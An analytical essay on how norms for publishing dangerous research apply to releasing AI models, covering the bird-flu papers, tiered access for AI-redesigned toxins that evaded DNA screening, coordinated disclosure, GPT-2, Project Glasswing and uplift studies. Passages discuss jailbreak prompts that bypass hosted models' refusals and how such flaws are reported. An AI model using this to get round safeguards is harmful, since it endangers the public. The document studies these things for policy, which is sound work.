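Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that John Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier, concluded that the government would need such a channel, and was frustrated that it still did not exist.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to look for a quick solution to the dispute over publishing two bird flu papers. To redact the papers and share the full details only with approved recipients, they would have had to settle who qualified, which organisation would decide, how to deliver the details securely to laboratories in many countries, and how to keep them confidential afterwards. Some participants doubted that the cuts would work, because both teams had used familiar techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing.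 Redaction might also have discouraged countries with bird flu outbreaks from sending virus samples abroad, which they do under an international agreement that promises them a share of the benefits. The group decided that redaction was not viable for these two papers and that full publication was better for public health.

Export law made things worse, which few people seem to have foreseen. The United States restricts the export of technology, including information, that could be used for weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share their results openly. GBH's *bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that the two teams lost this exemption when they agreed to withhold details, and that American and Dutch controls both took effect. The scientists could then barely share their work even with colleagues. When NSABB met again in March,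 officials had to obtain export licences so that foreign experts could read the revised papers, on printed copies that they had to hand back.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told reporters that the government had first led members to expect a sharing system and then told them it was impossible. That left the members to choose between printing everything and printing nothing.

#### The reversal

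On 30 March the board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons. The majority now thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They had seen new, unpublished evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. They also worried that censorship would damage international cooperation on flu.

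The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses were about as dangerous as the strain they came from. They also expected little immediate benefit from publication, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

So the board changed its mind partly because of the science and partly because the option it had originally wanted was no longer available. That makes the vote poor evidence for the view that dangerous details should always be public. Both the majority and the minority still wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need. The board urged the government to build one quickly because it expected to see papers that should not circulate widely.

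The government accepted the advice in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May with an unusual questionnaire about risk. The respondent conceded that an exceptionally competent laboratory could use the findings to start developing a pandemic strain. *Science* published Fouchier's paper later, on 22 June, because the Dutch government had kept its export controls in place.

In a commentary quoted in Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012), *Nature*'s editors then said that, for the foreseeable future, they would not cut key results from papers or let a third party distribute full versions to selected readers. They could still reject a paper outright. They argued that other scientists cannot check or build on a paper without its methods. They also could not think of a sensible way to decide who should see the full version, and they expected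 anything sent to university laboratories to leak.

Some of these difficulties are smaller for an AI model, because a developer can let evaluators use the model on its own servers without giving them a copy, whereas a journal can't take back a method once a virologist has read it. What evaluators learn can still leak, and someone has to decide who counts as an evaluator. Export law could also matter again if the developer and the evaluator are in different countries.

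### The Paraphrase Project

In October 2025 *Science* tried an approach that *Nature* had ruled out, with a paper from a Microsoft project on the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, so that nobody can simply buy the gene for a toxin. The researchers used AI protein-design tools to create altered versions of toxins such as ricin on a computer, and the screening software missed some of them.

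Microsoft's Eric Horvitz describes in *When AI Meets Biology* (Microsoft Research, 2025) how the team then adopted coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security. They worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months to develop and distribute improvements to the screening software, and disclosed the problem only once these were widely in use.

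The paper could still have helped an attacker, because it described how to disguise a toxin and where screening fails. The authors consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, who gave conflicting advice about what to release. They decided to sort their data and code into three tiers by hazard. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the middle tier sensitive technical data, and the highest tier the software that carries out the critical steps.

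A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the restricted material. Researchers apply to IBBIS with their name, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement specific to the material, including a promise not to disclose it. The restrictions can be lifted if the danger fades, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme indefinitely.

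Anyone can learn from the published article that the weakness existed and that screening has improved, but only scientists the committee approves can reproduce the work. This is less than the reproducibility the editors promised in 2003, because a sceptic whom the committee turns away has to take the result on trust. It is still much better than a redacted paper that nobody can check. Horvitz believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way of handling an information hazard.

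Money and an institution willing to do the vetting clearly helped this arrangement work where the bird flu scheme had failed. It also helped that the authors had designed it themselves before publication. The material was easier to divide, too. The dangerous part of the Microsoft study was mostly files, which the authors could remove and still leave a readable paper. In the bird flu papers, the mutations were both the finding and the information health officials needed. The harm was also easier to fix, because updating a DNA company's software is more feasible than changing people's immunity to flu.

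A model is closer to the Microsoft case because its weights are files, separate from a paper that describes how it performs. A developer could publish a helpful-only version's score on a test of virology knowledge, withhold the model itself, and let approved outsiders repeat the test. Vetted evaluators therefore have a claim to access that has little to do with safety, because journals want results to be reproducible and nobody can check the developer's results if only the developer can run the model.

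The process of choosing what to restrict was less orderly than the tiers suggest. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that worked with Microsoft, described the review of an early report on the results. He said reviewers' opinions varied widely, depending on their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious could have an outsized influence, because information was removed until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment, since that would have meant making the redesigned toxins to see how well they worked.

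Some of this may depend on what reviewers are asked. At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, said his outside experts had agreed fairly easily. The company had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and leave out imagined ones. That instruction suits a company that wants to release a model, and reviewers who follow it could miss a danger that takes a year to appear.

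There is no published record of how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many it refused or whether anyone broke the agreement, so the public cannot judge whether *Nature*'s worry about leaks is justified. Access may also favour scientists at well-known institutions. Valda Vinson, one of the *Science* editors who handled the arrangement, suggested at the workshop that people designing such controls should ask scientists with fewer resources for advice.

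### Machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to complete a checklist with each paper. In one item, they state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators. The organisers suggest usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters. Authors can answer that the question doesn't apply, and the organisers acknowledge that effective safeguards are difficult and ask only for a good-faith effort.

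Reviewers can enforce very little of this. They can notice that an answer is missing or contradicts the paper, ask for a better description, and refer the paper to separate ethics reviewers. They generally have no time to test a safety filter by attacking it, and may not have access to the model. The suggested safeguards also vary widely in strength. Usage rules on publicly posted weights bind only people who choose to obey them, whereas access restrictions keep the weights from anyone without approval. An author who used either one could truthfully answer "yes" to a question about safeguards.

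The same checklist includes a question on whether authors provide open access to their data and code, so a careful author may also feel pressure to release them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, has warned of such conflicts. In one of its scenarios, a team decides that releasing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference rejects the paper because it requires all data to be public. In another, a researcher who keeps a discovery quiet for fear of misuse gets no professional credit for it. A managed-access scheme like the one at IBBIS could ease both problems if conferences accepted it as a form of openness.

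A conference or journal can impose conditions only on people who want to publish or present there, and many developers don't. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said at the National Academies workshop that researchers can now post a model's weights and code before submitting a paper, alongside a preprint, or at any later stage. He said many people who build biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and have bypassed the process altogether. Large AI companies also announce models on their own websites, in reports that don't need a journal editor's approval.

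If a model's weights are already public, rejecting the paper does almost nothing to reduce the hazard. It may also deprive readers of the most useful part of the release, the account of how the model behaves and what its makers tested. A bird flu paper, by contrast, had to pass through an editor before most of the world could learn the method.

Publishers know about the gap. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, which reports on a September 2025 meeting with publishers and editors, identifies alternative publication routes as a weakness and calls for better management of sensitive data and code. The July 2026 US policy doesn't close the gap because it gives journals little more than advice.

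For most models, then, the developer has to do the editor's job before release. EvolutionaryScale did some of this with its protein model, ESM-3. The company tested the model's capabilities in areas of concern, asked outside experts to compare the risks and benefits of release, and left millions of viral sequences out of the training data. The published version was worse at some tasks involving viruses, which makes it less useful for vaccine development. A journal could not have limited the model in this way by asking for changes to the manuscript.

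## Responsible disclosure and staged release

Disclosure is an easier problem in computer security than in virology, because somebody can usually repair a security flaw, whereas a virus stays as dangerous whether an editor prints the method or cuts it. The security norm, coordinated disclosure (older writers say "responsible disclosure"), mostly concerns how long a flaw should stay private before the finder publishes it. AI developers have extended the idea to whole models, withholding them or releasing them in stages while other people prepare. How well it applies to a model depends on whether anything can be repaired and who would have to repair it.

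### From private report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between for finders and vendors since 1988. A vendor here is whoever maintains the software, which may be a large company or a couple of volunteers. CERT/CC describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A researcher privately reports a flaw and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or staff are short.
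3. It contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the details private.
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix, and where possible passes it privately to other companies that build on the same code.
5. A week or two before publication, the vendor and the researcher see a draft of the public notice and can comment.
6. On the agreed day they publish the flaw along with the fix, or with advice on limiting the danger if no fix exists.

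CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* normally sets an embargo of 45 days. CERT/CC then publishes the flaw whether or not there is a patch, so a vendor can't prevent publication by not responding. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

During the embargo CERT/CC shares the details with "anyone who can contribute to the solution" and whom it trusts. That includes outside experts, makers of unaffected products, and operators of critical infrastructure that may be at risk. This is probably the closest precedent in the older norms for vetted access to an AI model, since people get the dangerous material early because they can do something about it. (CERT/CC's own sponsors are also on the list, which is harder to justify on that ground.)

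Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors longer. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) describes its current rules. The team publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, and this period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Until this November, vendors could also get 30 more days for their customers to install a fix. The team dropped that allowance because attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. It also no longer considers whether the vendor has fixed the bug when deciding when to publish. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one.

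### Why the secrecy has to run out

If nobody outside knows about a flaw, the vendor saves money by leaving it alone and the customers carry the risk. Willis (2020), of Project Zero, recalled that when the team started in 2014, some fixes took more than six months. The team also repeatedly found that attackers had already discovered the same bugs. Vendors went on to fix nearly all the bugs it reported before its disclosure deadline, as Mayersen reported in *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*. That figure alone can't show that the deadline caused this, because vendors may have been getting better at security anyway.

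*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimates that once a flaw becomes public, the chance of the vendor releasing a patch at any given moment rises nearly two and a half times. However, Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 exploited flaws, which found that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and created no sense of urgency among companies.

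These results conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues studied information about flaws in general, while the later analysis covered only flaws that attackers had used. Its warning was about working attack code. Someone who finds a flaw can publish it on the deadline and withhold the attack code for longer.

Another reason CERT/CC discloses unfixed flaws is that, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. The deadline therefore discourages researchers from going public early, as well as pressing vendors to fix flaws.

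AI has strengthened the case for short disclosure deadlines. Anthropic, which now finds thousands of flaws in other people's software, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so nobody can expect it to stay private for 90 days. The full terms, in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allow an extra 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. The company will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

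Vendors warned Project Zero that if it suddenly shortened its disclosure deadline, attackers could learn of unfixed flaws, vendors could fix bugs with deadlines before more serious bugs without them, and some vendors could decide they would never meet the deadline and stop trying. The team took these concerns seriously enough to phase in the change over more than a year.

### Where a model differs from a program

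A tester who finds a prompt that bypasses a hosted model's refusals can report it privately. The developer can then adjust a safety classifier on its own servers, which protects every user at once. Ordinary software is rarely this easy to fix, because customers have to install each patch. But the adjustment may block the reported wording while a variation still works. If the model has open weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a private report mainly helps the developer with its next model.

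A jailbreak prompt may work on several companies' models. Reporting it to only one company leaves the others exposed, and publishing it exposes them all. Disclosure of software vulnerabilities has a similar problem when many products share code, so CERT/CC passes fixes to other companies before it publishes.

A dangerous capability is a harder case. When a model is very good at finding software flaws, that skill isn't a defect, and the developer can't remove it without making the model worse at programming. Thousands of software maintainers, many of them unpaid, have to fix the flaws the model can find in their code, so no single patch makes it safe to release.

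Staged release also lacks a deadline that outsiders can enforce, because the developer both identifies the risk in its own model and decides when to publish. In ordinary disclosure, an outsider finds the flaw and can publish it if the vendor stalls.

#### Reporting AI flaws

Outside testers of AI models have had weaker protection than security researchers. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so testers can lose their accounts or may fear a lawsuit, even when their work helps the company. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people testing in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or ban their accounts (a technical safe harbour). A 2025 proposal from a larger group, also led by Longpre, added a standard form for flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaws, and a centre like CERT/CC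 to pass each report to every developer affected.

Developers can't identify good faith from their logs, because someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent sends the same messages as someone who wants to make one. The 2024 proposal would have let universities or other independent bodies vet testers, and let suspended testers appeal. That seems workable for academics but less so for the hobbyists who find many of the bypasses. A safe harbour also protects people only when they test models they can already use, so it doesn't entitle anyone to a helpful-only model.

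People who use AI to test other software need protection too. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds no safe harbour for this work in any of the ten American state bills on advanced AI that it examines. A Michigan bill lists a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the risks that large developers must plan for. That duty gives them a reason to block requests that look like attacks, including much legitimate security research.

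### GPT-2, released in stages in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It immediately released a small version with about 120 million parameters and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

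The delay gave OpenAI and outside partners nine months to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the 355-million version and 6.72 for the next size up, so the last increase in size added little credibility. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but a website using it to screen millions of posts could wrongly flag many written by people.

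OpenAI released the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding it had also become less useful by then, because two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version of the full-sized model in August, trained with about $50,000 of computing. They argued that others could do the same, and that people who want to detect machine-written text need a large model to work with. Other critics had complained since February that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity and that academics couldn't check its claims.

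As far as anyone can tell, the critics were right that GPT-2 posed little danger. But a successful precaution would also have resulted in no misuse, and at the time nobody knew which explanation was correct. The episode is a weak example of coordinated disclosure because nobody could use the delay to fix readers' vulnerability to fake news. OpenAI used the time to study the hazard, and had no reason to keep waiting once it learned that the hazard was small.

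### Project Glasswing, 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), argues that other developers would soon have similar models and might release them less carefully, so defenders needed a head start on fixing flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

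The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The security writer Bruce Schneier dismissed the project as a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). If Mythos was no better, withholding it achieved very little. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Schneier and the institute could both be right, because carrying out an attack and finding a flaw are different skills.

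By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous release with an earlier Claude model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

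#### How much was fixed

Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, and Anthropic's figures don't include those fixes (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*), so outsiders can't count them. The public count covers only open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the May figures, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) has the later ones.

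| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported and not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws by November, and the backlog had tripled since May. The patch rate for serious flaws was hardly better. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. The company said that it was still early in the 90-day window and that some projects fix bugs without announcing it. It also admitted that it was adding to the work of overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

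By November outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers, partly because Anthropic and the firms lacked capacity. The other 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers without outside confirmation. In coordinated disclosure, the deadline is counted from the report, so a confirmed flaw that hasn't been reported has no deadline. In November Anthropic also acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

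*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counted only 217 fixes and about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, and noted that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The difference between 217 and 629 is unexplained, though VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently, in batches. The low number of attacks could mean either that the flaws were minor or that maintainers heard about them in time. VulnCheck's complaint about unchecked reports is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service that skips human review.

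Anthropic's ledger partly answers Schneier's objection that the company was asking people to trust it. For each undisclosed flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that the company had the details on that date. The hash can't show that those details were important.

OpenAI and the US government are trying to ease the bottleneck. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, which is based on its work with the programming language PHP. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The US government has announced a vulnerability clearinghouse named Gold Eagle. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought its promises were overblown, but said it could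 help organisations decide what to patch first.

#### What ended the restriction

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made wider release conditional on safeguards strong enough to stop misuse, which the company said neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed. Anthropic never required the reported flaws to be fixed first. In October, Glasswing's members moved to permanent access tiers. By November, the public could buy Fable, the more heavily filtered counterpart of Mythos, while thousands of the reported flaws remained open.

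Large partners with staff to write patches got a real head start, but volunteers got a much smaller one. Anthropic also didn't control how long the head start would last. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, whether or not maintainers were ready.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

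Anthropic had taken a different approach in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so keeping them secret would not have protected anyone.

The December weaknesses can be repaired by switching to the newer standards, but there is no vendor to notify, because everybody who runs an affected system has to make the switch. A 45-day deadline would have been reckless, since even Anthropic and OpenAI, who know exactly what is wrong, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, a date they brought forward from several years out.

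The companies also withheld the dates of discovery, so it is impossible to say how much time the secrecy gained. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster switch on 2 December, and conflicting warnings then unsettled markets. The joint statement came at the end of that week, so public alarm probably influenced its timing. The secrecy has ended only in part, since everything about the weaknesses except their existence is still secret.

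Without the algorithm's name, an organisation with a thousand systems can't tell which to move first. The companies would presumably reply that publishing the name would show every attacker with a strong model where to look. That is persuasive for now, and replacing old cryptography would soon have become urgent anyway. Telling the government first is more awkward, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones and so has a reason to want some flaws left open, though in this case it pressed for repair.

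The statement gives no publication date and no event that would trigger publication. The companies themselves note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. The same argument led Project Zero and Anthropic to shorten their deadlines.

### Restriction with an end

Security researchers accept long embargoes when a repair is slow. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor chips, and CERT/CC waits longer when a standard has to change. They don't accept an embargo with no repair under way and no end point. Coordinated disclosure therefore supports holding back a capability-sensitive version for a time, and giving it early to people who can fix what it finds or measure how dangerous it is. The developer should be able to say what has to change before wider release, and somebody else should be able to object if the developer keeps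 postponing it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's, which would help meet the second condition.

Responsible disclosure gives less guidance on a helpful-only model that could assist with biological weapons. Nobody can patch human immunity, so setting a deadline for public release would make no sense. The norm also doesn't justify withholding the model indefinitely, because it assumes that secrecy is temporary. A developer who wants to do that needs a different argument, about how much harm the model's release would add and what people would gain from having it. The norm does favour publishing what testers learn, once the developer has fixed any bypass they found.

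## Weighing the risks and benefits of a release

The case for withholding a model indefinitely depends on comparing the risks and benefits of releasing it. Biology funders ask for a similar comparison in their forms, usually in words rather than numbers. Writing the comparison as arithmetic makes it easier to see which disagreements affect the answer.

A developer with a hazardous version of a model can release it to the public, give it to vetted outsiders, or let nobody outside the company use it. The value of each option is:

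value = benefit − (probability of misuse × harm if misused × x)

Here x is the share of the harm that people could not already cause with other available tools. It is 1 if all of the harm depends on the release, and 0 if a malicious person could do just as much damage without it. The part in brackets is the marginal risk.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that public release would bring 100 units of benefit, vetted access would bring 70, and no outside access would bring none. Misuse would cause 10,000 units of harm, and its probability is 2% after a public release and 0.05% under vetted access. The expected harm is then 200 units for public release and 5 for vetted access. If x is a multiplier on that expected harm, the net benefit is 100 − 200x for public release and 70 − 5x for vetted access.

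| x | Public release | Vetted access | No outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 69.75 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 70 | 69.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −100 | 65 | 0 |

Public release is the best option only when x is below about 0.15. Once x passes 0.5, it is worse than giving the model to nobody. The value of vetted access stays roughly the same whatever x is, so a developer who knew nothing about x could still rule out giving the model to nobody, but couldn't choose between vetted access and public release.

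The hardest quantity to measure is how much more attackers could do with the model than without it, because nobody knows who the attackers are and their other tools improve every few months.

The threshold of 0.15 also depends on how much of the benefit remains under vetted access. If vetted access delivered 95 units instead of 70, public release would be better only when x was below about 0.03. A figure of 95 may be realistic for a helpful-only model, because its main outside use is testing, which a few evaluators can do. Vetting removes much more of the benefit of a model that helps people secure their own networks, because most of those people can't use it.

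Like risks, benefits should be counted only to the extent that they add to what other tools already provide. People who argue that a model adds little risk can forget this. Suppose other tools already provide 90% of both the harm and the benefit, so x is 0.1. The benefits then shrink to 10 for public release and 7 for vetted access, which makes public release worth −10 and vetted access 6.5. The table would seem to favour public release only if the benefits were left at their full value.

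### Choosing the baseline

Some developers already use marginal risk as a release test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's first open-weight model as "Limited" for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The rating means the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models.

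A risk assessment can reasonably include models that anyone can already download in its baseline, since nobody can take them back. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each added 10% to the total risk, each could call its own contribution small, but the total would end up about 2.6 times as high.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that researchers weighing the risk of publishing should consider what attackers could discover for themselves or get from each other, but not what other researchers have published or soon will. They think a researcher should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to make. By contrast, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, raises the concern in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use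 Foundation Models* (2024) that if other countries with capable developers don't restrict open weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

Shevlane and Dafoe are right to discount releases that are only predicted, because each developer can use the others' expected behaviour as an excuse to release, and the prediction then comes true. But they go too far if they would also ignore files that are already public.

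For a reduced-safeguard version, the baseline also includes what people can already do with the developer's public model. If users can easily talk the public model out of its refusals, the reduced-safeguard version mostly saves them some effort. If the public model's weights are available, the added harm is close to zero, since people can remove the refusals themselves. The better the safeguards on a hosted model, the more harm its reduced-safeguard version could add.

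### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

A release can help both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe describe what determines which effect is larger. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they can't understand and apply it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the disclosure and more people start working on a defence, provided that an effective defence exists and is easy to distribute. This comparison covers only security, so a release that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits.

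The case for publishing software flaws is strong, because a patch removes the flaw completely and attackers might well have found it on their own. The case was weaker when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. It is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

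Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI can be used to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Detection may not solve the problem either. Grover's developers found that the fake news articles left after a detector had filtered the model's output were harder to detect.

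Since 2020, models have become much better at hacking. Defenders can patch the software that hackers target, so disclosure should now favour defenders more than it appeared to then. But patches help only if maintainers can keep up, and they could not during Project Glasswing.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps some attackers much more than others. The ones who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For model weights, that includes people who can run a model but can't afford to train one. A release could therefore give almost no help to a state laboratory or a complete amateur but a lot to a competent group between them, and an average across all attackers would hide this difference.

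Even when the dangerous facts are already in a library, x can be above zero. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) separates data hazards, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. It also describes attention hazards, where pointing out a potent possibility increases the risk even if the facts are public. An attacker has countless methods to choose from, so a model that ranks them by promise does part of the attacker's work. Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, and Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing.

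### Evidence on biology

Researchers usually measure AI's help in biology by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. If the first group succeeds r times as often, then a fraction 1 − 1/r of its successes depended on the model, which gives a rough value for x. Doubling the success rate gives an x of 0.5, and an increase of about 18% would reach the threshold of 0.15 in the invented example.

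*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. In this group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI. The AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

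Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical one by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That corresponds to an x of about 0.3, with a range from zero to about 0.6. The best physical evidence is therefore compatible with either verdict in the example.

The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Correct answers are not the same as harm, but if they were, x would be about 0.76. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, point out that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds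 little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. Tests on a screen don't measure manual skill or access to a laboratory.

The physical barrier may be weakening. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a set of biology tasks for AI agents, reports that a model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested novices using models from mid-2025. People with basic university training are closer to the Goldilocks zone, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

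All these comparisons use a world without AI as the baseline, but a developer deciding whether to release one more model also has to consider the models already available. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.92 for the completeness of its protein-design plans, against 0.88 for two leading closed models and 0.55 for human participants. Releasing either closed model would add almost nothing to the planning ability already available, although planning is only a small part of making a weapon.

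### Evidence on hacking

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes AI as adding rungs to a ladder that an attacker has already partly built. A model can supply most of the rungs in hacking, but several of those in biology are physical, such as growing cell cultures in a laboratory, and a model can't supply them. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months.

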